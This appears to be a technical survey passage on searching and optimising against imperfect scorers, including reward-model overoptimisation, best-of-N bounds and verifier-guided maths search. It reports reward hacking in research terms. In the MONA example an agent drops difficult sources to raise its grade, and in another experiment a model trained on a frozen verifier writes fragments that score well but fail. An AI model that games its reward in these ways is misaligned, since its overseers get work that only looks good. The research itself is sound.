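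Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test UCT for pathology in chess or any other real game. UCT showed few signs of the problem in Pearl's board-splitting game, where minimax fails badly, but they could only use small boards. Artificial trees help researchers find out what can cause pathology because they can change one property and keep the rest fixed. How often that cause occurs in a real task must be measured separately, and Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that users plot UCT's performance against search budget in their own application before relying on it.

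### Adding search to a trained agent

In 2021, Gal Dalal and colleagues found that adding search often made trained agents play Atari video games worse. The agents had learned to play without search, and were then made to look ahead before each action. The search used the game's own simulator, so it predicted future states and rewards exactly, and it scored the states at its depth limit with the agent's trained value function.

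Dalal and colleagues attributed the poor decisions to the states that the search reached. An agent learns mostly from situations its own choices lead to, so its value estimates are least accurate after actions it would normally avoid. A deeper search scores more of these unfamiliar states and takes the highest score, which may be an overestimate.

The selection effect can quickly reverse a decision. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1, an unfamiliar one is worth 0, and all the states below an action are equally good. The scores of these states have independent errors, with a standard deviation of 0.3 below the familiar action and 1 below the unfamiliar one.

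| States scored below each action | Average top score, familiar action | Average top score, unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 2.51 |

The agent usually chooses correctly with one state each, but with 100 each it usually chooses the worthless action, even though it knows exactly how the game works and its scores are right on average. Dalal and colleagues corrected for the larger scoring errors in states reached through unfamiliar actions, and search then improved the agents' play without retraining.

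Unlike these agents, Leela's network was trained on games from a program that searched before every move. Dalal and colleagues also trained new agents with tree search from the start, and in several Atari games these did better than agents trained without it.

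## Experiments that optimise a learned reward against a known true one

Dalal and colleagues could see that search had made their agents worse because Atari games keep score. A language model's answers have no such score. People can judge them, but tracing how a learned reward fails under optimisation takes more judgements than most researchers can afford. Researchers therefore use a second scorer in place of true value:

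1. They choose a scorer they trust, such as a large reward model or a set of program tests, and treat its scores as true. These are the gold scores.
2. They use gold scores to label examples, and train another model, the proxy, on the labels.
3. They optimise a system against the proxy alone.
4. They score the results with both.

Overoptimisation begins where the proxy score keeps rising and the gold score starts to fall.

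### The first curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI established the design for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold scorer, which stood in for the true reward, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

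They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-N generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence. For best-of-N it has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. If no two answers tie, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the original model, and the best of N answers has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density under the new distribution, where $\log u$ averages $-1/N$:

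$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N+(N-1)\left(-\frac1N\right)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 2 this is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.19, and for N = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 0.999 = 5.91. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score over the original model followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it wears off. Each method has its own values for both. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table illustrates the curve's shape with invented coefficients, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$.

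| N | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The decline is slow because the distance grows only with the logarithm of N. Someone who stopped at 1,000 answers in this example would see no decline.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the data they used to find them would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of optimisation, because its slope at zero is infinite.

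Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model for the same gain, so a given KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

The selection effect alone can't explain the fall, because with independent Gaussian noise, stronger selection still raises the average true value. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal failure, in which the optimised answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. That is plausible, but the curves don't rule out other errors that depend on the true value.

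The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which these methods often exploit, did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

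### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In OpenAI's experiment, larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as proxy size grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't. The experiment compared only two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

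Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers is relevant to any one prompt. If a policy has learned from $M$ comparisons and may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the original, its gain is at most

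$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give the policy no information about the rest. The best of $n$ independent Gaussian values is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, so even perfect information about those answers allows only a limited gain. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Moving the policy further than about $\log(pM)$ from the original model should bring no more gain.

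To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score over values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation between proxies trained on noiseless labels, and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for diminishing returns than for the square-root formula.

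The theorem also explains only why the gain stops growing, since the ideal proxy in its proof never makes the policy's result worse. The measured peaks assume the best N, which the researchers chose by looking at the gold scores.

### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

A reward model can be accurate on almost every answer and still cause best-of-N to choose a worthless one. Suppose true rewards and scores lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model is exactly right except on one worthless answer, which it scores at 1. If the language model gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, the average squared error is only 0.0001. But if no other answer scores 1, best-of-N will choose the worthless answer whenever it appears. It has a 1% chance of appearing in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 10,000.

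Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the original model's answers, and let $C$ measure how much more often a good policy gives its answers than the original model does. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with the good policy is at most about

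$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

The first term is the risk that the sample contains no good answer, and the second is the loss caused by the reward model's errors. The second grows with N because best-of-N can make some answers almost N times as likely as before. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the expression is 0.20 at N = 100, 0.33 at N = 1,000 and 1.00 at N = 10,000, where it no longer guarantees anything. The best choice is around N = 160, where the expression is smallest.

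Huang and colleagues prove that this worst case can happen. For any large N, some combination of language model and reward model produces a loss of about $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. Even with the best N, the loss can shrink only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method's loss shrinks as $\varepsilon$. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches more favourable conclusions about best-of-N, but also describes it as vulnerable to exploiting errors in a learned reward.

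### Stopping at the peak

If the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop optimising at the peak. Researchers can find the peak in these experiments because they have the gold scores. In practice, a developer would have to collect some trusted judgements and watch for a decline.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem covering best-of-N and several related methods. It states that as selection gets stronger, the true reward keeps improving, declines from the start, improves and then declines, or declines and then improves. Because there is at most one turning point, the best setting would be easier to find. The paper's method, HedgeTune, uses examples with both proxy and true rewards to find it.

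As stated, for any bounded true reward, the theorem is too strong. Rank the answers by proxy score and suppose their true values are as follows: 0 in the bottom half, 1 from there up to the top 1%, 0 within the top 1%, and 1 again in the top 0.01%. The average true value of the chosen answer is then

$$(0.99^N-0.5^N)+(1-0.9999^N).$$

| N | 1 | 6 | 500 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
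| Average true value | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

It rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if the average true value has at most one turning point as the proxy score increases, which may often be roughly true across many prompts. It is a poor guide to a single prompt. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a model answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy of 12 million parameters picks the best answer:

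| N | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something used for stirring | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Stopping at the average peak over all prompts would therefore still be too early for some prompts and too late for others.

### Penalising distance from the original model

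Another way to limit optimisation is to subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward during reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. With the penalty, training reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score did not improve. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. In theory, a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors have heavy tails.

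Huang and colleagues use a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster when a few answers become far more likely. Their method doesn't retrain the model:

1. Generate N answers and score them.
2. Find a cutoff $\lambda$ such that the weights $\max\{0,(\text{score}-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1. Here $\beta$ is a setting chosen in advance, unrelated to the coefficient in the curves above.
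3. Generate new answers one at a time and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more random answer if all N are rejected.

For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.02$, the cutoff is 0.8 and the highest weight is 10. Answers scoring below 0.8 are excluded, and no answer becomes more than about 10 times as likely as before, however large N gets. The bad answer with probability 1 in 10,000 would then appear at most about 0.1% of the time, instead of 63%. A quantilizer protects against rare mistakes in the same way.

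Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because it treats a high score on a rare answer as a possible error. They prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the method's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N fell once N was large enough, but the accuracy of the pessimistic method did not.

The drawback is a weaker search when the scores are accurate. In the example, the average score of the returned answer is about 0.93, compared with 0.99 for best-of-100. The right $\beta$ also depends on the reward model's error, which developers have to estimate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes a variant of best-of-N that eliminates the problem in theory, but notes that it may be too conservative in practice.

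Another cautious approach is to train several reward models and trust a score only if they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this helps in a setup like OpenAI's. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it. One would expect this if models trained on similar data share some of their mistakes, because they can then agree on a wrong score.

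### Learned scores against running the program

For computer programs, researchers can run the program and check its output instead of using a gold reward model. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, compared selection by execution with selection by a learned verifier, a model that scores a program without running it.

Their first experiment is small, with 60 tasks and programs made of a few arithmetic operations from a set of six. The learned verifier is a linear formula based on how often each operation and each pair of operations appears, so it can't represent what most programs compute. Choosing among candidates by executing them raised the share of correct outputs from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. With the learned verifier, the share peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10.

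A larger version, with about ten billion possible programs, did not reproduce the collapse. With the weak verifier, the share levelled off, from 0.191 at 256 candidates to 0.184 at 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. With a stronger verifier, it kept rising, from 0.056 to 0.357. There was also no significant decline when a strong language model judged real Python programs, though this was tested only up to 32 candidates per problem. A weaker model's choices captured 84% of the reward available from execution when there were two candidates and 73% when there were 32.

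So a fixed verifier can lead to a decline, a plateau or continued improvement over the range tested. A better verifier helps, but these experiments can't show whether it prevents a decline or only postpones it.

### Fresh labels

Every system in the curves above optimised a fixed proxy. Developers can instead retrain the proxy on gold labels for the system's current answers. AlphaZero similarly retrains its evaluation function on the results of new games.

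Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and assume that the coefficients stay the same and distances add up. Each round gains $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$, so the total is

$$d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.3$ and $d=10$, one round gains 3.1 and four rounds gain a total of 7.3. The paper does not test this, and the formula must fail for very short rounds because it is wrong when $d$ is near zero.

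Reddy M and Karmakar did test fresh labels when they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The model wrote short Python programs for 400 training steps under four kinds of reward. Three came from the same simple learned verifier, which was either frozen, retrained every 25 steps on the results of running 10% of recent programs, or retrained equally often on a language model's judgements. The fourth came from running every program.

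| Reward used in training | Final proxy score | Best executed reward | Final executed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Retrained on a model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Retrained on executed programs | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Execution | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

With the frozen verifier, the model ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens that scored well and almost never worked. Retraining the verifier on executed programs prevented most of the damage, and worked better than retraining it on judgements. But these are single runs, and the verifier was deliberately simple. Even the model trained on execution finished a third below its best, so overoptimising a learned score can't explain all of the decline in the other runs.

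In the tiny language, 150 labels on the programs that the verifier ranked highest helped more than 1,500 labels on random programs, because they exposed the errors that selection was exploiting. This advantage disappeared on real Python code. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that the verifier's average error on fresh labels would track how far it was being exploited, but they found almost no correlation, so fresh labels weren't a reliable warning either.

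### Optimising one step at a time

An agent that acts over many steps can also exploit a reward by planning, using an early action to make a later score easier to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval to remove the incentive for such plans. The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its current step, which is the ordinary immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

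Suppose an agent selects sources for a summary and then writes it, and a grader checks the summary against the selected sources. Discarding the difficult sources raises the grade from 6 to 9.

| First action | Grade in the second step | Overseer's approval in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all sources | 6 | 2 |
| Discard the difficult ones | 9 | −1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first action with the later grade, so the agent learns to discard sources. Under MONA, the first action earns only the overseer's approval, so the agent learns to keep them. The overseer doesn't have to know about the trick, as long as discarding sources doesn't look useful. This works only if the approval doesn't depend on the later grade. Otherwise, the grade would still influence the first action.

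In game search terms, the agent looks one step ahead and uses the overseer's approval as its evaluation function, which also limits its ability. If the overseer doesn't understand why a sacrifice wins, an agent trained this way has no reason to make it, even if ordinary training would have found it. The loss of capability therefore depends on how well the overseer can judge a step before seeing its results, and should be greatest in tasks where the best plans surprise people.

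MONA also still lets the agent exploit errors within a single step, for example by writing a summary that fools the grader or making an action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they consider such exploits easier to deal with than plans spread over many steps. The remedies for overoptimised scores still apply to each step.

### What counts as the true reward

These experiments all measure how far a proxy differs from a scorer that the researchers chose. In the riddle example, the gold model scored "a pothole" at 0.55 and "a sponge" at 0.48, although a sponge is the usual answer. By the gold model's scores, choosing from 30,000 answers instead of 10 was an improvement, but most people would probably disagree.

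Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their curves show the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Both models also used the same architecture, so they may share faults. If both overrate long answers, for instance, longer answers count as real progress in the experiment, and overoptimisation starts earlier than the curves suggest.

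Running a program is a more reliable check than scoring it with a reward model, because a broken program still fails when run, however fluent its code looks. But tests check only the cases that someone thought to include, so a program can pass them all without doing what its user needs.

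## Experiments on language models searching with step scores

Best-of-N scores only complete answers, so a language model can write a page that builds on a mistake in its second line. Developers can instead score answers while the model is still writing them, drop those that look bad and continue the rest. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes this kind of depth-limited search for maths problems.

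The search starts from the bare problem, and its states are partial answers. Each action adds one reasoning step, such as a line of working. A state is terminal once it contains a final answer, and its result is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. There is no opponent, so a partial answer has a true value of 1 if any continuation leads to a correct solution. Nobody can check every continuation, so the search needs an evaluation function.

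Researchers mostly use one of two learned models to score partial solutions. A process reward model scores the steps written so far, usually by predicting whether they are correct. An outcome value model predicts how likely the language model is to reach the right final answer from those steps. If a step is correct but unlikely to lead to the right answer, the process reward model should score it high and the outcome value model should score it low.

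### One round of beam search

Beam search extends several partial answers at once. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use a simple version that keeps $b$ of $K$ candidates at each step:

1. The language model writes $K$ possible first steps.
2. The scorer rates each of these partial answers.
3. The search keeps the $b$ with the highest scores and discards the others.
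4. The model writes $K/b$ continuations of each survivor, which gives $K$ candidates again, and the search returns to the second step. It stops when all $b$ answers are complete.

Suppose the problem is to find the price of ten tickets when each costs $8 and every fourth one is free. Two tickets are free, so the answer is $64. The search keeps two of four candidates, and the scores are made up for this example.

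| Candidate | Score | Can still reach $64 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step** | | | |
| Ten tickets cost $80 at full price | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| A quarter of the tickets are free, which makes 2.5 | 0.80 | no | yes |
| Two of the tickets are free | 0.70 | yes | no |
| Each group of four costs $24 | 0.60 | yes | no |
| **Second step** | | | |
| $80 at full price; a quarter are free, so subtract $20 | 0.85 | no | yes |
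| 2.5 are free; pay for 7.5 tickets | 0.80 | no | yes |
| 2.5 are free; round up to 3 free tickets | 0.70 | no | no |
| $80 at full price; two are free, so subtract $16 | 0.60 | yes | no |

Three of the four first steps were fine, but after two rounds both surviving paths lead to the wrong answer, $60, because the scorer twice overrated the idea that a quarter of the tickets are free.

Beam search never returns to a partial answer it has discarded, whereas a chess program that misjudges a line can search it again on its next turn if the position still allows it. Beam search also considers only the steps the language model happened to generate, while a chess program can list every legal move.

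### A precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers met a similar problem before anyone used process reward models. A neural translation program assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a translation's score is the product of these probabilities. Programs normally use beam search to look for a high-scoring translation, but it often misses the one with the highest score. A more thorough search can find translations with higher scores, but these are not always better translations.

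In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested this with a search that always finds the highest-scoring translation. Every added word lowers the score, so the search can safely drop a partial translation once it scores below the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

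| Search | Missed the highest score | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word each time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 kept | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the highest-scoring translation contained no words. This can happen because a translation's score is the product of its step probabilities, which shrinks as the translation gets longer. If the program gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately and 0.7 to each word of a good translation, a good 10-word translation scores $0.7^{10}=0.028$, well above the empty one. A 20-word translation scores only 0.0008, so the empty one ranks higher. Consistent with this, the highest-scoring translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or parts of words).

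Beam search worked because it missed these translations. Larger beams missed fewer of them, and quality fell as the output became too short. For the same language pair, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, reports a best beam size of 10.

Dividing the score by the length of the translation corrected the lengths, but exact search still did slightly worse than ordinary beam search, with a BLEU of 36.4 against 37.0 on the part of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne could run both. These problems arose because the score was a poor proxy for quality, not because of a depth limit, since exact search scored complete translations.

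### Searching against simply trying again

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete answers independently and all of them are kept. They tested two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one complete answer is correct.

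Search guided by a process reward model beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with one complete answer per problem. With 32 answers, it trailed repeated sampling by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH, while search guided by an outcome value model trailed by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH.

Both methods finished the same number of answers, but search wrote eight candidates at each step for each answer it kept, so the comparison favours search. Its early lead is therefore less impressive than it looks, and its later deficit is worse.

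The deficit was largest on the harder problems, which search is supposed to help with. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, using DeepSeekMath. For the last column, Yu and colleagues left the hardest problems out of the training data.

| Scorer | Complete answers | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, none in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
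| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search guided by step scores can beat independent sampling when both produce few answers, yet fall behind as the number grows. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 10% with one attempt to 97% with 32. Suppose also that search always solves three quarters of the problems, but on the remaining quarter the scorer ranks every good first step so low that search discards it. Every answer search finishes on those problems then begins with a bad first step, so its overall success rate stays at 75% however many answers it produces.

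To test whether the scorer caused the losses, Yu and colleagues examined searches in which an outcome value model chose which 8 of 64 candidates to keep. They had the language model complete each partial answer 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted the partial answer as valid if any completion reached the right answer. They blamed a failure on selection if the search had valid candidates at some step but kept none of them, and on generation if the model wrote no valid candidate at some step. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and problem set.

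These percentages are rough. A partial answer that leads to a correct solution once in 50 attempts has a 72% chance of failing all 16 completions and being counted as invalid. But a partial answer with just one correct completion out of 16 counts as valid, even though the search might well have lost it later anyway. The conclusion still looks sound, because Yu and colleagues also found that increasing the number of first-step candidates to as many as 256 improved the selection little and sometimes made it worse, while the share of problems with a valid candidate kept growing.

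The experiments tested two ways of relying less on the scorer. The first chose survivors at random, with better odds for higher scores, and raised the share of successful selections by 2 to 12 percentage points. The second completed each partial answer once and scored the complete version with the same model. It worked best when it ignored the original score, with gains of 2 to 6 points. The experiments measured these gains only for selection at single steps, so the effect on complete searches is unknown.

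### Scores are less reliable early in an answer

Cinquin and colleagues compared search with best-of-N by the accuracy of one final answer. They used Qwen2.5-Math, which also has 7 billion parameters, and its process reward model on 23 sets of maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy over the sets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score at the last step | 72.7 |
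| Beam search, keeping 4 | 71.9 |
| Keeping the best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6 |
| Most common of eight answers | 71.4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Keeping the best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 |
| *At least one of eight answers correct* | *79.8* |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8, though both generated considerably more text. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scored partial answer anywhere in the tree, did much worse. It stops at the first complete answer it reaches, so it has no other answers to compare with that one.

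Cinquin and colleagues also tried to improve the choice at each step. Their method kept generating candidates until the expected gain in score from another one fell below a set threshold. In theory, this finds higher scores more efficiently, but it didn't improve accuracy, and neither did considering 20 candidates instead of 6.

The likely reason is that the scores predict success less well early in an answer. The correlation between a partial answer's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 chose by the score at the last step, where the scores are most reliable. The version of Monte Carlo tree search tested also used only the scores of complete answers, and it ranked best among the tree searches on average. Beam search had to use the early scores as well.

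The scorer was also less reliable on problems unlike those in its training data, GSM8K and MATH. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one language model with one scorer, so a more accurate process reward model might give search an advantage.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) compared ordinary beam search using process scores with best-of-N in 16 settings. Beam search was more accurate in five, less accurate in nine and equally accurate in two. Four of the five settings where it did better used the same language model and the larger of two search budgets, so the result can depend on both.

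### Why a dead end can get the top score

Joo and Klabjan also give a mathematical account of how search goes wrong. They call a partial answer viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer, and a dead end otherwise. In their model, each score is the true value plus a bounded bias and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent across candidates.

Suppose the search keeps only the top-scored candidate. There are $N^\star$ viable candidates and $N^-$ dead ends, and before the noise no viable one leads a dead end by more than $\Gamma$. With $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, their theorem states that for any cutoff $\lambda$,

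$$\Pr(\text{a dead end wins})\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^\star}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^-}\right].$$

The first factor is the probability that the noise on every viable candidate stays below $\lambda$. The bracket is the probability that at least one dead end has noise above $\Gamma+\lambda$. If both happen, that dead end overcomes the largest possible lead and gets the top score. This is the selection effect applied to two groups, and the larger group has more chances of a lucky score.

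The bound shows that dead ends are most dangerous when viable candidates are rare. In the following table, before noise is added, every viable candidate scores two standard deviations of the noise higher than every dead end. The probabilities are exact rather than lower bounds.

| Viable candidates | Dead ends | Chance that a dead end wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 63 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 56 | 0.07 |

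Going from 8 candidates to 64 makes the choice much worse if all the new ones are dead ends, but much better if one candidate in eight is still viable. So under the Gaussian assumption, generating more candidates from the same model should usually help. Yu and colleagues found little or no improvement from up to 256 candidates, which suggests that independent Gaussian noise isn't the main problem. A scorer that overrates a common mistake will overrate it every time the model makes it, as in the ticket example.

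The danger also grows with the length of an answer. If the search has a 5% chance of losing its last viable candidate at each step, it still has one after 10 steps 60% of the time and after 20 steps 36% of the time. Joo and Klabjan's theorem shows that more steps give more opportunities for a fatal mistake. It doesn't prove the claim in their summary that dead ends become more likely to get misleadingly high scores as reasoning gets longer, and it even assumes that the noise never increases from one step to the next.

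Keeping $w$ candidates instead of one reduces the risk, because the search then loses every viable candidate only if at least $w$ dead ends outrank them all. The theory also treats dead ends as final, but a language model can sometimes correct an earlier mistake, so a real search may recover from some of them.

### Keeping candidates that differ

Joo and Klabjan propose maximin search to address the shared errors that their theorem leaves out. They assume that similar partial answers have similar scoring errors. Ten versions of the same idea may then all be overrated, so the search should avoid filling its beam with them.

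The method measures the similarity $k_{ij}$ of each pair of candidates from the scorer's internal representations, from near 0 for unrelated candidates to 1 for identical ones. It then chooses the set $S$ of $m$ candidates with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i\in S}\text{score}_i\;-\;B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}k_{ij}}.$$

If the errors vary smoothly enough, with $B$ limiting their size, the second term is the most by which the set's total score can exceed its total true value. The search therefore picks the set with the highest worst-case total true value.

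Suppose two candidates score 0.90 and 0.89 and differ only in wording, while an unrelated third scores 0.80. With $B=0.2$, the near-identical pair gets $1.79-0.2\sqrt4=1.39$. The first and third get $1.70-0.2\sqrt2=1.42$, so the search keeps them. If it could keep only one candidate, the penalty would be the same for all three, so it would choose the highest-scoring one as usual.

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search on GSM8K, 500 MATH problems and the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a hard American competition. They used two small language models and a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. In all 16 settings, maximin search was at least as accurate as best-of-N, and it added less than 1% to the running time.

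Maximin search reportedly achieves average relative gains in accuracy of 17% to 35% over ordinary beam search, but average gains calculated from the main results table are only about 3% to 28%. Most of the gain comes from AIME, where each year's set has 30 problems and the models solved few of them. In one setting, accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is little more than one extra problem. On GSM8K and MATH, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. Maximin search probably does improve accuracy, but only modestly.

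### Going back a step

Another remedy is to let the search undo steps. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) first show how small errors add up when it can't. Suppose a program writes strings of the letters *a* and *b*, which should be equally likely, but the evaluation function overrates every string ending in *a* by 10%. The program then writes *a* 52.4% of the time. In a string of 100 letters, the difference is too small to notice. In a string of 10,000, the program writes about 5,240 *a*'s, a count that a fair process would almost never reach.

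In this setting, the value of a partial answer is the chance that the language model will complete it correctly. Their method, VGB, moves around the tree of partial answers at random. From a partial answer $s$, it can go back one step or add a new step $a$, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

$$\text{back: }\hat V(s)\qquad\qquad \text{add } a\text{: }\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat V(s_a)$$

Here $\hat V$ is the score and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the language model would write step $a$ next.

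The true value of a partial answer is the average true value of its continuations, weighted by how likely the model is to write them. With accurate scores, the method is therefore equally likely to go back or forward. If a partial answer scores 0.6 but its continuations average only 0.2, the method goes back with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. So although it enters overrated partial answers too often, it also leaves them more often. Beal's consistency search for games used the same kind of comparison between a position's score and the scores of the positions that follow it.

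Rohatgi and colleagues prove that these two effects cancel if complete answers have exact scores and every other score is within a fixed factor of the true value. The complete answers that the method returns then have almost exactly the right probabilities. The number of moves in each run grows with the square of the answer's length. Some runs end on an unfinished answer. Repeating the run until it ends on a complete answer raises the total number of moves to about the cube of the length. Without exact scores for complete answers, they can prove only a weaker guarantee.

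VGB aims to sample correct answers faithfully instead of finding the single best one, and the researchers tested it on small tasks. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of the test cases were closer to the right distribution with VGB than with a method that never backtracks, but two other measures showed no clear difference. VGB generally needed more computation. The researchers did not test it on maths problems like those in the other experiments.

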